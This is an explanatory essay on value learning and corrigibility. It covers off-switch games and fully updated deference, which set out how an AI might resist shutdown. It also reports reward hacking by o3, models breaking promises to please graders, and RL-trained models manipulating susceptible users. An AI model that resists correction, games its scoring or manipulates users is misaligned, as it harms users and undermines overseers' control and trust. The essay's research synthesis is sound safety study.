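In an example from the CIRL paper, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1 and initially considers every split equally likely. If it assumes she makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment, it can infer from two staples only that she prefers staples.

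| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

She gives up 0.02 in value herself, which leads the robot to produce 4.1 more. Teaching the robot this way benefits her whenever she values a paperclip at between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL to learn from a demonstration on a grid. An ordinary expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator trying to teach the robot also visited a second good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot had less regret after the teaching demonstrations than after the ordinary ones.

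People who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason to behave differently from how classical IRL assumes, which is another source of misspecification. The simulated teacher also knew exactly how the robot learned, which few real users do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution to the game might just transmit θ to the robot, after which ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough. For real people, finding an efficient way to communicate what they want is a large part of the problem.

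### The off-switch argument

A machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can act immediately and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and let a person decide.

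Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12 to a person. Acting immediately is worth 5 − 6 = −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to the person and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 5 on average.

If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, she allows the good action with probability 1 − $e$ and the bad one with probability $e$. Deferring is then worth

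$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10\,(1-e) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 12\,e = 5 - 11e,$$

which stays above zero until $e$ reaches about 0.45. A person who does only slightly better than a coin toss is still worth consulting.

In general, if $U$ is the value of the action and $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it, the advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big).$$

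Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ, the robot's incentive to let the person decide whether to switch it off, is never negative when the person judges perfectly, and is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad. A lightning strike that could switch the robot off creates no such incentive, because lightning doesn't depend on what the person wants.

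The robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. The two possible values are the same throughout the table, but the probability the robot assigns to the good one varies.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 5 | 45% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |
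| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes people would want a robot not to let someone switch it off. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the calculation that leads a robot to withhold the switch is the same when its confidence about what people want is misplaced. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't pick useful actions to propose.

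### Repeated choices, costs and private information

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) tested how much the result depends on its assumptions. A *corrigible* machine lets people correct it or switch it off. In the original game, the robot makes only one choice, so it loses no later opportunities by switching off. Suppose instead that there are 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot now knows which action is bad, so it can still earn 99 points by ignoring the instruction and proposing the good action in the remaining 99 rounds.

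A "wait" button fixes this case by letting the person reject an action without ending the game. An instruction to switch off then implies that nothing else the robot could do is worthwhile. The person must again judge well, which is harder when she has to assess long plans.

Asking also takes people's time. At 99% confidence, deferring gains at most 0.12 in the example above, so a robot that takes this burden into account will act without asking if the burden is greater than that gain. Freedman and Gleave don't consider this necessarily bad, since few people would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug.

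Another problem arises when the machine knows things the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The person knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. The four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
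|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to say yes when she has the new version and no when she has the old one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational person half the time, even though both players want the same thing.

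The assistant could always defer if it could tell her everything it had observed. But Garber and colleagues also found cases where limited communication made it defer less. This matters most for very capable systems, which are likely to have a lot of information they can't easily convey to the people overseeing them.

### When the machine has the wrong prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered programming errors. In one scenario, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and switching off is worth 0. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine calculate the possible values as 2 and 54. Both are better than switching off, so the faulty machine treats an instruction to shut down as a human mistake and carries on. The −50 outcome then occurs 5% of the time, which lowers the average value by 2.5, more than the machine can gain in the other cases.

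A wrong prior has the same effect. In the off-switch example, a robot that assigns zero probability to the −12 outcome can't learn from the person that the action is bad, no matter how often she reaches for the switch.

Carey also looked at ways to patch the faulty machine. Programming it to obey every shutdown instruction helps, unless it can avoid the situations in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down gives it a reason to shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what the machine would lose by shutting down, it will avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit.

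Any method can fail if implemented wrongly, but people need an off switch when something else has gone wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls his broader objection the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act.

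The off-switch example shows why. If the robot can find out for itself whether the action is worth +10 or −12, it can stay on, learn the answer and act only if the action is good. This is worth 5 on average, the same as deferring to a perfect judge and more than deferring to anyone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned this possibility, though in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

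A person loses nothing if the machine learns their preferences correctly, but it may finish learning and still be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that considers only three possibilities: people want the universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people try to switch it off, it finds out that their favourite colour is red and makes red paperclips. Its uncertainty about the colour didn't protect anyone, because it never considered that people might want something other than paperclips or staples.

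In an exchange published there, Stuart Russell replied that such a machine must have started with a prior that gave no probability to what people really want. With a better prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that a machine whose final estimate was only 0.1% off would probably still do far more for people than they could do for themselves.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the time and resources needed to gather it, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people can currently write down would lead to values far from human ones. A perfect rule would make switching the machine off unnecessary, but if the rule were wrong, the machine still wouldn't let anyone correct it.

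They disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. Earlier results on unknown planners and slightly wrong discount factors suggest that it could, at least in the worst case. A broad prior over rewards doesn't help if the machine's assumptions about how people behave are wrong, although a machine can also learn from what people say. Uncertainty about rewards is therefore most useful while the machine has much to learn and people can still fix its learning rule, but it doesn't replace an off switch that works when that rule is wrong.

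Some newer proposals give shutdown a value of its own. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference above the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. It also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people guarantees the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps shutdown within an assistance game but treats it as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

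### An assistant that builds houses

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in Minecraft from a blueprint the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the person builds and help with the rest. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players 1 point, and each mistake loses them 1.

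An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain reward by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

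The assistant's quality depended heavily on how the person was simulated. Models that assumed nearly optimal or Boltzmann-rational building predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 sessions.

In the main study, 16 people each built a house once for practice and then four more times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone removed one or two wrong ones.

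This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but the goals were unusually clear. Every house had a complete blueprint, which the training program used to calculate the reward. No such blueprint exists for what someone wants from life. The study also didn't test whether the assistant would let people switch it off.

Later work makes the games easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives strategies that a robot can compute while working, and solves exactly those problems in which a single step can resolve its uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) has the person and the assistant interact repeatedly, and gives efficient methods for both to learn nearly optimal policies.

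### Human feedback as reward inference

Developers of language models more often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which also infers a reward from choices. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual model of this choice is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,A)}{\exp r(x,A) + \exp r(x,B)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $A \succ B$ means that the annotator prefers answer A. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β set to 1. If annotators choose A 73.1% of the time, A's reward must be 1 higher than B's.

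A neural network called the *reward model* learns to score each answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the network generalises, it can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

Developers then train the language model's policy π to produce answers with high scores:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

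Here $y$ is an answer that the model writes and $\pi_0$ is the model before this step. The second term penalises the new model for moving far from $\pi_0$, and η sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose $\pi_0$ could give only two answers, A and B, and was equally likely to give either. With η at 0.1, the ideal trained model gives A more than 99.99% of the time, although more than a quarter of annotators' choices favoured B. Training can therefore make a model almost always give an answer that annotators only moderately preferred.

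RLHF shares most of its assumptions with IRL. Both treat human mistakes as noise, so if annotators consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the RLHF reward model learns to score confidence highly. A single reward function also has to represent annotators who disagree. The comparisons don't determine a unique reward function either, because adding the same number to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves them unchanged.

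Comparisons have an advantage over watching people act. Annotators can judge answers that they couldn't have written, and developers can choose which answers to compare. But annotators can judge only what they notice. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this rewards a model for fooling the annotators. They add that training a model to give highly rated single answers discourages it from asking what the user meant.

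In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so deceiving them doesn't increase it. RLHF instead estimates the reward first, then trains the model as if the estimate were correct. This training makes highly scored answers more likely, but it doesn't ensure that the model has adopted the annotators' aims.

#### Assistance games for conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing RLHF with an assistance game in which chat messages are the actions. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that needed several messages to understand the task would have a reason to ask questions. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. The assistant would no longer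 benefit from fooling the user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge or exploiting gaps in the tests.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) implements part of this idea in a method called REVOIR. It describes possible user intents in ordinary language and weighs the benefit of asking a question against the user's effort in reading and answering it. To make the test more realistic, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user it has to help. Researchers now also study simulated users themselves, for example in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

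### Inverse reinforcement learning in language-model training

Researchers also apply IRL to language models more directly, by inferring rewards from expert answers instead of comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys this work.

Developers commonly begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce expert answers one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, this is equivalent to a form of IRL. The trained model therefore contains a reward for each token, which the method extracts by comparing the model with a checkpoint saved earlier in training. If the finished model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the checkpoint gave it 0.25, the token's reward is the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.25, about 0.69. Developers can then use these rewards to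 train the model further with reinforcement learning.

The formula from Cao and colleagues implies that a reward extracted this way is still ambiguous. The reward shows which tokens make an answer more like an expert's, but not why the expert wrote them.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a method called R-AIRL to train a reward function that scores steps of reasoning. The training is adversarial, so the reward function learns to tell expert reasoning from the model's while the model learns to score well on it. On mathematics, general knowledge and medical questions, training with this reward beat supervised fine-tuning in most of the settings tested. Using the reward to choose among candidate answers raised the share of correct first choices by up to 17.4 percentage points. The reward function also located faulty steps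 with up to 86.1% accuracy.

These results show that IRL is useful when developers have good examples but no easy way to write a reward. However, the results mostly concern imitating a skill. A reward that gives high scores to sound medical reasoning can help a model reach the right diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient would accept a treatment's side effects to live a few months longer.

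## Systems that know what people want and do something else

Language models can now give sensible answers about what people want in a wide range of situations. Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem this solves. Some think getting human values into a form people can use was a large part of the problem, and language models have made it much easier. Others think the hard part was always making a machine act on those values.

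### The dispute over GPT-4

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about any outcome its user can specify, but doesn't understand what the user wants. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. The user could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries. Yudkowsky argued that no short list of conditions would cover everything the user cares about.

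Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should change how people think about this difficulty. If someone describes the explosion to GPT-4 and asks whether the user would be happy with it, it will explain why not. Barnett argued that GPT-4 therefore already gives people something close to a function that takes a description of an outcome and judges how good it is, roughly as well as an ordinary person would. People can question it, check its answers and use it in training other systems. He accepted that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had thought a superintelligence could understand human values, but people couldn't safely consult one. He concluded that human values are easier to specify than many had feared, though he granted that a machine might have this function and not aim for the outcomes it rates highly.

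Yudkowsky replied that his warnings had always been about getting values into a machine's preferences, not its model of the world. He agreed that a machine must represent values to pursue them, but he compared progress on representing them to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but bad bearings were never the reason nobody could build one. His colleague Rob Bensinger had made a similar point in a 2013 essay about a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care.

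Both sides agree that a system can know human values without pursuing them, and that GPT-4's good answers don't settle what it would do with more power. They still disagree about what the earlier warnings claimed and, more importantly, about how much a usable judge of outcomes helps.

A language model helps a good deal in separating what people want from their mistakes, because it supplies the human judgements that behaviour leaves out. A developer who wants to train a machine towards good outcomes can now get a score for almost any outcome in seconds.

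However, the score is approximate. As with ambitious value learning, an approximation good enough for answering questions may not be good enough for a powerful system that pursues whatever scores highest. A model trained on a better judge's scores might still not adopt the aim behind them.

### Cheating despite knowing better

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, instead of doing the task as its designers intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many examples from the organisation's tests of AI systems on programming and AI research. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that does a calculation very fast. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out.

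After o3 produced its plan for the fast program, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain this case, though it could explain older cases of reward hacking. The AI that exploited the points system in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no concept of a race. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably thought its tricks were what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of its cheating.

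A correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that o3 had considered the user's intention while planning, because the question itself might have prompted it to. METR also tried making the intention clear in advance, by adding different instructions to one of its tasks and running o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the task was to help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

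These results are hard to explain as a lack of knowledge, but o3 may not have taken the tasks seriously, since the story about the scientists was contrived and o3 could probably tell. It may have treated the tasks as puzzles in which unusual solutions are welcome. People who did METR's tasks could earn money for good scores, yet METR knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

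How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. In HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one problem o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function in RE-Bench, or because the problems were harder.

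METR points out that the model's score in these tests had no effect on its training, so the cheating was probably a habit left over from earlier training in similar environments. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, and cheating sometimes earns one. METR warns that developers can't be confident the habit is gone just because they no longer see it, since penalising the cheating they detect may mainly remove the obvious kind.

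### When the observed agent is the grader

A model could learn many separate tricks in this way. It could also learn a more general strategy of inferring what its *grader* rewards and producing that. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. Here the language model is the observer, and the observed agent is the grader instead of a person. The model infers the grader's preferences much as an assistant infers a user's, but it acts on the grader's preferences even where the user's are different.

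It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it knows what people want but is pursuing something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when several reward functions fit the same behaviour. Observers can sometimes solve it by watching the agent in a second environment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach by changing what the model believed about its grader.

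Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader likes a certain feature of code, such as double quotation marks, while users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the first copy used double quotation marks more often than the second, its choices followed the grader's taste more than the users'.

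If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested. If they had taught the model only about the grader, the result would have been ambiguous, because a model trying to help users could infer that users like what the grader rewards. The documents also never described how AI models respond to graders, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

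Let $r_1$ be how often the feature appears in the code of the copy that learned the grader likes it, and $r_2$ how often it appears in the code of the copy that learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm of the odds is useful because a model that already uses double quotation marks 98% of the time can't increase that rate by much, however strongly it is affected.

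Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew which party the method should identify. It mostly identified the right one, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers put this down to weak training of that version, partly because the original model had already favoured the grader.

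They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-only training run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the leadership, its choices changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents, which would have strengthened their response to all of the documents.

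A preference for one kind of quotation mark does no harm, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty in place of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and then received a coding task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
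|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Switching what the grader and the leadership wanted multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. A test in which the model could falsify official reports showed a similar pattern.

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. But learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word nine times out of ten. Its honesty seems to have depended on whether it expected honesty to score well, which would be a poor basis for trusting it where nobody is grading. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

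The experiment also links reward-seeking to the cheating that METR found. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack shifted towards the grader's taste by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more attentive to its grader.

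### What makes reward-seeking spread

If some training produces reward-seeking and some doesn't, developers need to know what makes the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

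Suppose, for example, that training consists of 10,000 attempts at tasks. If the attempts are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, training can strengthen a trick that works on only one kind up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, it can strengthen such a trick at most 10 times. Working out what the grader wants is useful for every kind of task, so training can strengthen it up to 10,000 times in either case.

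*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. With enough variety, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

Variety in the training tasks doesn't by itself explain why a model would seek reward rather than try to do what people want, because both approaches work on every kind of task if the grading is accurate. When the grading is flawed, the reward-seeker scores higher, and adding accurately graded tasks never gives the other model an advantage. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a wider range of training tasks will be enough to remove reward-seeking.

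A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that the reward doesn't target but that training selects anyway. It draws on the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. The part of the equation that deals with selection is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

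To apply it to a language model, let $z$ be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $w$ be the answer's score. Then $\bar{z}$ is the share of answers with the trait, $\bar{w}$ is the average score, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to score higher.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the grader in their reasoning. These answers score 0.6 on average and the others 0.5. If each round of training reproduces answers in proportion to their scores, their share rises to 11.8% after one round and to 41% after ten. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a small advantage compounds.

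The covariance is the same whether mentioning the grader raises the score or only accompanies something that does. For example, the model might mention the grader mostly when it reasons at length, and only the length might improve its score. The trait would still spread just as fast, so a reward may be unsafe even if it doesn't directly encourage anything bad.

### How often assistants do what people mean

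Most of this evidence comes from model versions without safety training, or from tasks with an exploitable score. Assistants often do what their users intend. METR detected no reward hacking in more than 99% of o3's runs on its HCAST tests, although it thinks it missed some cases. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8 in which about 5% of the sampled training episodes showed signs of grader awareness in the model's internal activity. These included episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

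Training can also improve the figures. OpenAI researchers tested whether good behaviour learned in one domain, such as health, carries over to others. They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness about uncertainty in realistic conversations. These conversations were only a small part of the usual training, but the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate*. The benchmarks included tests for deception, flattery and reward hacking.

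This is the best evidence here that training can make a model act on what people want and not only describe it. If good behaviour carries over from conversations about health to programming tasks, the model has probably learned something more general than a list of approved answers. But it might have learned to behave well whenever someone seems to be checking. A reward-seeking model that recognised the benchmarks would also do well on them, so a count of improved benchmarks doesn't distinguish it from a model that acts on what people want. An experiment like Højmark and colleagues' on the same model might distinguish them.

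More capable models still have this problem. METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing programs that work only on the test cases or playing down problems in their results. It calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", so these systems don't yet seem to pursue high scores consistently.

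Barnett's claim about knowledge has held up well, because o3 recognised, when asked, that its plan went against the user's intention. Yudkowsky's reply that knowledge doesn't produce motivation has also held up well. The same model can do what people intend in nearly all runs on one set of tasks and ignore their wishes on another, depending partly on what its training rewarded in similar situations. This is evidence against the idea that making a system care is a single obstacle that developers either overcome or don't.

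### Using a model of a person against them

The models in these examples neglected what people wanted. A system can also use what it has inferred about a person to get something from them. The simulated video recommender in an earlier section used information about users' weaknesses to keep them watching, but its designers had given it that information and set it to maximise viewing.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users, similar to the "thumbs up" that real users can give. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval, though nobody intended them to. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

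Another set of invented numbers shows why training would produce such a selective strategy. Each entry gives the share of conversations that earn approval.

| What the assistant does | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 30% | 95% | 31.3% |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 70% | 95% | 70.5% |

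An assistant that manipulated everyone would get very low ratings, so if it couldn't tell users apart, it would do best to be honest. Once it can tell them apart, it can get slightly higher ratings by manipulating only the susceptible ones. A more accurate model of people therefore makes the assistant worse for the people it identifies as vulnerable.

The overall rating rises by only half a percentage point, which a developer could easily take for a small improvement in quality. Reading a few conversations might not help either, because there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 includes none with a susceptible user.

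Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training on approval can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

A related problem occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence of the rewards that kept flattery in check. The episode shows that training on real users' approval can make a model serve them less well, though it is not evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users, since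 it flattered users in general.

Researchers have also tested how much a system's persuasiveness gains from knowing about the person it is talking to, with mixed results. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from that of the human debaters.

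*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with various language models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased the change in opinion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or prompting it to pack its answers with information, had larger effects.

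The larger study gives the better estimate of how personalisation affects the average person's political opinions. It is less informative about the danger that Williams and Carroll describe, because manipulating most users did not increase their models' reward. If personalisation moved 2% of people by 20 percentage points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to identify the people most likely to be susceptible and measure the effect on them separately.
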